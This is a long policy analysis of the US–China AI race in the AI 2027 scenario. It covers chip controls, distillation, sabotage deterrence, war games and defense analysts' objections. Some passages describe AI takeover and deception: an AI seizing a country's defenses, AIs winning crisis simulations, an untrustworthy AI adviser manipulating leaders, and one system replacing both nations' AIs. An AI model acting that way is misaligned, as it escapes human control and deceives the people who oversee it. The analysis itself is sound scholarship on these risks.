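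The story's figures for computing power are also close to Epoch AI's estimates. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. In the story, the United States has 70 percent and China 10 percent in August 2027. Epoch AI's list covers only a minority of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs.

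### Distillation and theft

In the story, China closes part of the gap by stealing a model. In reality, the US government has complained mainly about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

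Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. An anonymous American official, who had a policy to defend, said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers, also anonymous, called it one factor among several.

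Distillation would help China much less in the conditions of *AI 2027* than it does now, because a company can only distill a model it can query, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, China would have to steal weights or research secrets, as it does in the story. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. But stealing documents is much easier than stealing several terabytes of weights from a guarded data center.

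### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese companies can also rent the chips they can't import. They could use Nvidia's best products through overseas data centers until November 19, 2026, when the US government began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

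According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A company's latest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. So even if every new model came as close to the American frontier as before, Moonshot would be about three months further behind on average. With less computing power, each model would probably fall further short as well.

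In *AI 2027*, the United States tightens its chip controls in August 2027, and its lead over China then grows from two months to three. The real rule, which came a year earlier, should also lengthen an American lead, but it gives China's leaders a reason to think that time is against them.

### The 2026 summits

Diplomacy went further in 2026 than in the story. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

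Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But neither side put that into a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

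The written record is therefore narrower than Bessent's description. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment. Bessent's version would cover far more if the two governments put it in writing, and it would forbid what both armed forces do in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where generals take humans out of the loop in 2028.

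The 2026 agreements set no limit on the size of models either country may train and provide for no inspections. But the two governments were discussing superintelligence at the highest level before anyone had built it, whereas in the story American diplomats are still ignoring Chinese offers a few months before it arrives. The incident channel could be useful sooner, since a Chinese official who found an American AI agent in a Chinese network would want to know whether someone had sent it.

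### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that expects to lose the race could threaten to sabotage the leader's AI project rather than negotiate. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival that cares about survival has reason to stop the leading country's AI project. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. The rival could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. They argue that a leader that expects this will not try for dominance. They consider sabotage relatively easy and think that this kind of deterrence, which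 they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the situation between the major AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance which steps would provoke which response, to build data centers far from cities, and to let rivals see enough of each other's projects to avoid panic.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, which does research for the US government, criticize MAIM. They point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a country attacking first to stop a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone. They also doubt that sabotage would be so easy, because a company can spread its work over many sites, protect them and rebuild. Nobody can say precisely when a project is close enough to superintelligence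 to justify an attack, so a country might strike too early or not at all. Bombing a nuclear power's data centers could also start a much larger war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds a condition that is hard to meet. Security at each AI project must keep out terrorists and criminals but still let rival governments watch the project and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier AI, think both visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high now because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, though that could change. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

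In *AI 2027* the condition no longer holds by the end of 2027. China has moved its project into one guarded zone, OpenBrain has security meant to stop hostile governments, and cyberattacks can do little more than slow either project. The remaining threat is to bomb the data centers, which a nuclear power would find the hardest threat to carry out.

In the story, the American government's plans include an attack on Chinese data centers, but only as a last resort if its lead is in danger. The country in the lead might therefore also be the one to strike first.

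Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a real government would launch such an attack. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to treat it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. The objections are therefore strongest now and weaken as the capability date approaches.

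### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence rests on assumptions that also count against it. People who want the United States to race, such as Aschenbrenner, usually assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack before the project succeeds.

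They argue that racing could avoid this danger in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many data centers. Or China might think it can win, in which case the race is close and the United States may lose.

An AI strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. If the owner kept control, the few people who commanded the AI would have enormous power at home.

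Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would most like both to hold back, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country is better off racing whatever the other does. Some invented payoffs show the difference. Higher numbers are better for the country that is choosing:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
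|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Inspections help by raising *p*, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so strongly.

If the 3 in the bottom left were a 5, the country would always race. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about that number. He thinks a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe, which raises the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman put that value lower because of the risk of war, loss of control and tyranny.

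Verification may also be harder than they suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But in 2026, the models companies sell for writing business software are the same ones they use to speed up their own AI research, so an inspector would have to check what each data center was doing, not just that it existed.

The trap is weaker if the first assumption is false. Nuclear forces would probably survive for several years after superintelligence arrives, especially if their owners prepared, so a trailing country has less reason to start a war. But a government that isn't confident of this could act as if its deterrent will fail.

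### What the exercises found

Tabletop exercises are the closest available thing to a test of these arguments. In those run by the team behind *AI 2027*, one person plays the AI, as Adler describes doing in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable in that time. He began by rolling dice. The AI's goals vary between games, so the other players can't know at the start whether it is on their side. Adler notes that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

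Changing the governments can change a game's outcome. In one game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organizers expect in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, called "Optimal China", China's government was worried and competent, and the AIs won easily. China wanted a treaty, but it had much less computing power and few allies, and even trading partners such as Brazil would not back its proposal against the United States. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal at the start.

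At one point in the game, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan immediately became more important, because a month of its chip production was now much larger relative to the computing power that remained.

Intelligence Rising, a separate game, has been running for longer. Its organizers have run 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, usually with four teams representing governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

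RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) examines the narrower question of what American officials would recommend. Participants advised the President in six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have passed a threshold for AGI and asked for government help.

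The participants did not take either claim for granted and spent much of their time on whether the technical evidence was believable. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if it destabilized relations with China and bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Many also wanted to spend more and relax energy rules, as the US government has since done.

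Other exercises point to similar problems. A companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's senior members had to recommend a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about Chinese AGI, with players representing China and American agencies. Players struggled to verify their intelligence and to decide on a proportional response.

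### How well players predict governments

The players in these exercises don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. In the AI Futures exercises, a quarter of a year passes in about half an hour, so the person playing the president has perhaps ten minutes for each month, and nobody has to persuade Congress. In the RAND scenario, China's decision is part of the script, so the runs are evidence about American conduct but not Chinese conduct. Most players have also chosen to spend several hours on superintelligence and know the purpose of the game, so they are unlikely to dismiss the subject, whereas a real leader may not take it seriously until much later.

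An exercise can also be right about a conflict without predicting what leaders will do. The Pentagon's 1964 Sigma war games, whose players included senior officials, suggested that bombing would not make North Vietnam give in. The players had a fair idea of how the enemy would respond, but the United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 anyway.

The exercises are useful mainly for showing which options people consider when they are losing. In games designed by different groups, trailing players have considered force, theft and a treaty, as the theorists expect. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations and *AI 2027* drew on about 25, but runs built on shared assumptions can't give the probability of a war.

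So far, the US and Chinese governments have been more cautious than the players in the exercises, but nobody has yet shown either government a superhuman AI. By December 2026 the United States had used licenses, accusations and summits against China's AI industry, and China had relied on its own chips, rented foreign ones and distillation.

### How a rival's response moves the dates

In the scenarios, the rival's main responses would change the timetable in different ways:

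| Response | Arrival of superintelligence | Military dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the leader's AI | Little change | A shorter lead, perhaps too short to use |
| Sabotage the leader's research | Months later | At least as many months later |
| Bomb its data centers | Months to years later | Unpredictable, because of the war |
| Blockade or invade Taiwan | Little change if the leader already has its chips | Probably a year or more later |
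| Protect nuclear forces | No change | Years later |
| Agree to a verified slowdown | Later for as long as it holds | Later for as long as it holds |

The effect of sabotage can be estimated by assuming that research speed is proportional to computing power, as *AI 2027* roughly does when it considers hidden data centers. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes nine months, from March to December 2027, to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. If China slowed OpenBrain's research by 40 percent throughout, as American hackers slow China's in February 2028, the nine months would become 15 (9 ÷ 0.6) and superintelligence would arrive in June 2028. If strikes destroyed half of OpenBrain's computing power at the start, the nine months would become 18. Both delays are short compared with the time needed to build weapons.

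In the story, Taiwan makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips, but OpenBrain already owns the ones it uses to reach superintelligence, so an attack on the island in August 2027 would come too late to prevent that. It would do much more to disrupt the next step, building millions of robots and drones, which also need chips.

An agreement between the US and China would have the largest effect, but the 2026 summits fall far short of the years-long slowdown that *Plan A* proposes. A deal would also have to come early. The "Optimal China" game suggests that nine months before superintelligence may already be too late for the weaker side to get one.

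A trailing country that noticed the danger in August 2027 would have only four months to stop superintelligence, but probably more than a year before the new weapons were ready in large numbers. In that time it could disperse its launchers and hide its submarines, so dominance is likely to come later than the scenarios suggest if it responds competently. A crisis could come much earlier, while the trailing country still thinks it can stop the leader, even if none of the new weapons exist yet.

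## Objections from defense and national-security analysts

Several scholars of war and security dispute that superhuman AI will decide the military balance, a claim that could be right even if a scenario gets every factory date wrong. Some doubt that AGI will arrive soon, or at all. Others think it may, but deny that it would give any country control over a nuclear power.

### War, judgment and organization

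Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech, who wrote "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" with Gartzke, makes the most sweeping objection. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world.

Lindsay's argument about war starts from the OODA loop, the military's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors already observe more than people can, and some weapons can act without them. AI adds prediction by filling in missing data. People still have to supply judgment, which means choosing goals and deciding what a government will sacrifice for them. Lindsay thinks machines can't do this because they have nothing at stake, so he expects automated warfare to depend even more on people.

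Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes a more modest argument, which doesn't depend on the nature of machines, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND and Perry World House commissioned from Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, he argues, people would still have to settle thousands of details of production, and thousands more before armed forces could use the swarm. Each decision affects people who want different things and keep some of what they know to themselves.

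Fearon points to Arrow's theorem, a proof that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and greater intelligence can't change that. The generals who argued in 1942 over whose weapons to cut had a conflict of this kind. Biddle's work on the Gulf War also suggests that organization and skill matter as much as equipment.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, comes closest to a reply. He expects procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control to slow military adoption, but he thinks delay will become intolerable once a rival moves faster. *AI 2027* suggests another answer, since its AI is good at politics and wins over the people who have to agree. Arrow's theorem also allows an exception for a dictator, whose ranking satisfies all the other conditions, and in both endings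 of the scenario a very small group, or an AI, makes the decisions.

Fearon's argument supports a later date for fielding superhuman AI, but not for developing it. Lindsay also rejects the prediction that such AI would decide the military balance, but his point about judgment doesn't rule it out. A government could choose its own goals, let an AI do nearly everything else, and defeat a rival that did not.

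### Being first and spreading a technology widely

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who directs Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that countries gain power from a technology by using it widely. Benjamin Franklin proved that lightning was electricity in 1752, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not get power outlets until many years later, and no country captured the market. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because it was better at production.

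Horowitz and Kahn therefore want the United States to train its officials, modernize its data systems and buy AI that is useful now. They think a dash for AGI could leave it with the best models but less benefit from AI than China gets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that AGI is a misleading milestone because AI's effects depend on long-term diffusion, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025).

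Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the Perry World House collection that China's leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and put it to better use. Beijing would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to sabotage them. China's lead in robots and factories makes this a sensible strategy.

The scenario writers' best answer is that a superintelligence could do much of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies, whereas electricity could not design generators or train electricians. The Pentagon's experience is mixed, since Maven spread slowly and GenAI.mil very quickly.

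Horowitz and Kahn also cite surveys in which 88 percent of companies' AI pilot projects never reach production. That sounds worse than it is. If a company runs ten pilots and each has an independent 12 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72 percent

Adoption can be quick despite many failures if each attempt is cheap. A failed drone program costs more than a failed chatbot, so the argument from diffusion is strongest for weapons that have to be manufactured and weakest for hacking, which Aschenbrenner expects to come first.

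The objection is mainly about the fielding date and the policy advice. The advice holds up fairly well even if AGI is close, because armed forces that already use AI could adopt a better model faster. Horowitz and Kahn say that many of the policies they favor would also speed AGI's arrival, and that officials should keep thinking about AGI.

### What would count as "decisive"

RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI poses five hard problems for national security. The first is "wonder weapons", sudden inventions that give the first country to build them a large advantage. The second is a slower shift in the global balance of power. Mitre was warning about both, but the distinction also helps his critics, because people who write about a "decisive" lead often don't say which they mean. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Mitre, Horowitz and their co-editors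 note that several contributors describe a race for a weapon that nobody has defined.

Fearon calls this Calvinball, after the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone supposes that AI could hack a rival's nuclear command, he answers that the rival would disconnect it. If they then suppose a perfect missile shield, he answers that the rival could smuggle in small nuclear bombs, perhaps along drug routes. If they add that AI could detect all smuggling too, he replies, "That would really be something." A writer who can give AI any power that physics allows can defeat every defense, so the exercise can't help anyone choose a policy.

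Fearon's test is whether a country could take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. That would require either a disarming first strike, which nobody could rehearse, or a nearly perfect defense, and he thinks neither is likely.

Economic growth would not be enough either. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by risking nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AGI would make a country stronger without making it much more willing to risk losing a city.

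This objection attacks the outcome. Fearon writes that it does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't weaken it. Its limits lie in the kinds of victory it covers:

| Meaning of "decisive" | Would the rival's nuclear weapons prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Conquering a nuclear power | Yes, if enough of them survive |
| Winning a war over limited territory, such as Taiwan | Not reliably, because it depends on who will risk more |
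| Replacing the rival's government from within | Probably not, if it sees no attack to answer |
| Producing many times as much as the rival | No, but output alone does not give control |

Fearon agrees with part of the second row. He thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, but guesses that better targeting would favor defenders overall because attackers have to cross open ground.

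The third row, in which an AI manipulates a country's leaders, is the best reply in defense of the scenarios, since the United States wins that way in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he considers mass mind control fanciful. *AI 2027* requires only that a few leaders trust an untrustworthy AI adviser.

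Lindsay takes the complaint about vagueness further. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and he thinks AGI writers contradict themselves so often that they can reach any conclusion they like. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger and co-authors, who write that leaders will be unable to trust their intelligence and also that machines will kill with great precision. The example is weak, because a missile can hit its target even when the general who fired it is wrong about the enemy's plans.

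### Forecasts that help cause a race

The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses the advertisement to show how AI companies promoted the idea of a race. Politicians of both parties took up the idea. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it instead of imposing European-style rules on American developers, and Senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. The administration then called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race".

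Critics fear that forecasts of AGI dominance can speed up the race they predict. If officials believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, they relax safety rules and move faster. China then speeds up in response, which seems to confirm the forecast. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, made this charge against *AI 2027* in a comment quoted in Inference Magazine's review. She thinks the scenario makes the bad outcome more likely by presenting it as unavoidable and burying its key assumptions. Marcus says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who hoped to slow AI by warning about it sped it up instead.

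The missile gap is a good precedent. In the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 long-range missiles of its own. American fear was one cause of the threat that Kennedy had described.

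Aschenbrenner is more exposed to this objection than Kokotajlo and his co-authors, since he recommends racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes a race, notes that *AI 2027* predicts one without endorsing it. Kokotajlo's team later wrote *Plan A* to show how governments could avoid one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, also questions how much the story of a race with China matters, because he thinks the real race is among mostly American companies that would still compete if nobody mentioned China.

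The charge is about policy advice, and it doesn't make the scenarios' dates less likely. If forecasts of a race help to cause one, they become more accurate. That feedback can also stop. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that Eric Schmidt, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Wang, later argued in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI.

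Sarah Kreps of Cornell University takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race could be safer. But she assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. If companies kept their best models secret, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, a faster race would add to the confusion.

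### A military writer who accepts rapid AGI

Not all defense writers are skeptics. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Ben Zweibelson expects AI that exceeds human ability within a decade and calls it the ultimate asymmetric weapon. Military doctrine usually holds that the character of war changes while its nature does not. Zweibelson thinks AGI could change the nature of war too because, unlike nuclear weapons, it may pursue goals that no human chose.

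He begins with a short scenario of his own in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027. By 2030 American defenses can stop any incoming missile. On May 27 of that year, the American AI takes control of the country's defenses, and within 12 hours the Chinese AI attacks. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning people to 17th-century conditions overnight.

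Zweibelson calls a conflict like this a "phantasmal war", one that humans may be unable to follow or even notice. Its main target is a society's shared sense of what is real. An AI could flood social media with convincing fakes while crashing markets and cutting off power, until people no longer knew whom to believe or whether they were at war.

Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks a rival might attack before a country could put its AGI to use. He adds that some governments might consider even a nuclear strike justified during that period.

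Zweibelson accepts the early date and the overwhelming outcome, but he adds little independent support for either. He relies heavily on Aschenbrenner, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He also doesn't explain how the United States would build a perfect missile shield in about three years. His idea of war through confusion is more useful, since it would need no shield or factories.

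Brundage, who expects AI to do nearly all computer work by the end of 2027, worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human understands what is happening. The term is modeled on the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Such a war could happen with AI far short of superintelligence if armed forces had already handed over enough of their decisions.

### Buterin: the defenders would have AI too

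Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, writes from outside the defense field. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) leaves aside when superhuman AI will arrive. He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, and he argues that a society able to develop them could also protect itself much better against a biological attack.

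He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, and quick detection of infections by a factor of three. Stronger immune defenses would add a factor of 1.5. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so these measures would reduce that number to between 0.7 and 1. An outbreak dies out when the number stays below 1. That leaves little margin for the most contagious diseases, and an AI might design a worse one, but Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter it.

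He also expects AI to help defenders more than hackers in the long run. A person could resist a superhuman persuader with advice from a slightly weaker AI. By the same argument, a short lead gives a country much less military power than the scenarios suppose if the second-best AI is good enough for defense.

A reply comes from the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which Consensus-1 has replaced both countries' AIs by 2030, leaving no strong AI on the humans' side. Buterin concedes that his defenses would work only if Consensus-1 did not control the people or AIs running them, could not hack them all, and could not persuade everyone that they needed no defense.

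He objects to the outcome and to the advice to build one dominant AI and hope that it is safe. He would rather spread AI widely, including through open-weight models, to keep any one actor from getting far ahead. That would strengthen weaker countries, but it would also give hackers and terrorists better tools before defenses were ready.

### Expectations that 2026 overtook

Recent progress has most clearly undermined the arguments about what AI can't do. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, 2024), Trent Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 rested on leaps of faith. He said that models could not reason. The best one scored 43 percent on abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent, and GPT-4 got fewer than 10 percent of five-digit multiplications right. He also expected a shortage of training data, perhaps by 2028, and saw no solution to hallucinations,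 the false statements that models present as fact.

The claim about reasoning has not held up. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A lack of data has not stopped progress so far either. Unreliability remains a problem. For example, Anthropic's models explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

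Other critics made similar mistakes. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, and that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. Inference Magazine's review guessed that even a superhuman coder would make an AI company's research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. The low end now looks wrong, because Lifland and his colleagues' November 2026 estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was already well above it, before anyone had announced a superhuman coder.

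Kannegieter's point about policy has held up better. A government that thinks it has three years to win an existential race can justify almost anything, including measures that damage research and cooperation. With ten more years, it could work on safety and build some trust with its rival. If AI is arriving faster than he expected, there is less time for safety work and for building trust.

### How much the experts' dates are worth

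Few of these writers give dates, and those who do mostly date AGI itself:

| Analyst | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer |
| Zweibelson | Within about a decade of 2026 |
| Inference Magazine's review | No AGI date; a superhuman coder between 2027 and 2035 |
| Mueller | Not before the 2030s |
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years, or about 2040 to 2055 |
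| Lindsay | Chance of about zero in 2027, 2030 or 2041 |
| Fearon | No date |

The predicted dates vary too widely for an average to be useful. Expertise in war is also little help in predicting AI, and AI experts have a poor record themselves. In a 2014 survey cited by Zweibelson, 41 percent of experts said that AI would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Brundage, who knows the companies best, has come closest so far, although he expected too soon, by the end of 2025, that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics.

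The critics deserve more weight on what military force can achieve. Fearon can point to 80 years of confrontations in which no nuclear power has conquered another. But none has attempted a disarming strike on another, with or without superintelligence, so his confidence rests more on reasoning than on tests.

Only Mueller discusses the period after AGI arrives. He assumes that armed forces, economies and national leaders will need "more than a few years" to integrate it widely. He gives no calculation for this estimate, but it doesn't depend on his date for AGI. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and integration took four or five years, AGI would be widespread in armed forces by the end of 2031 or 2032. That is within the range of 2029 to 2033 that follows from Aschenbrenner's figures.
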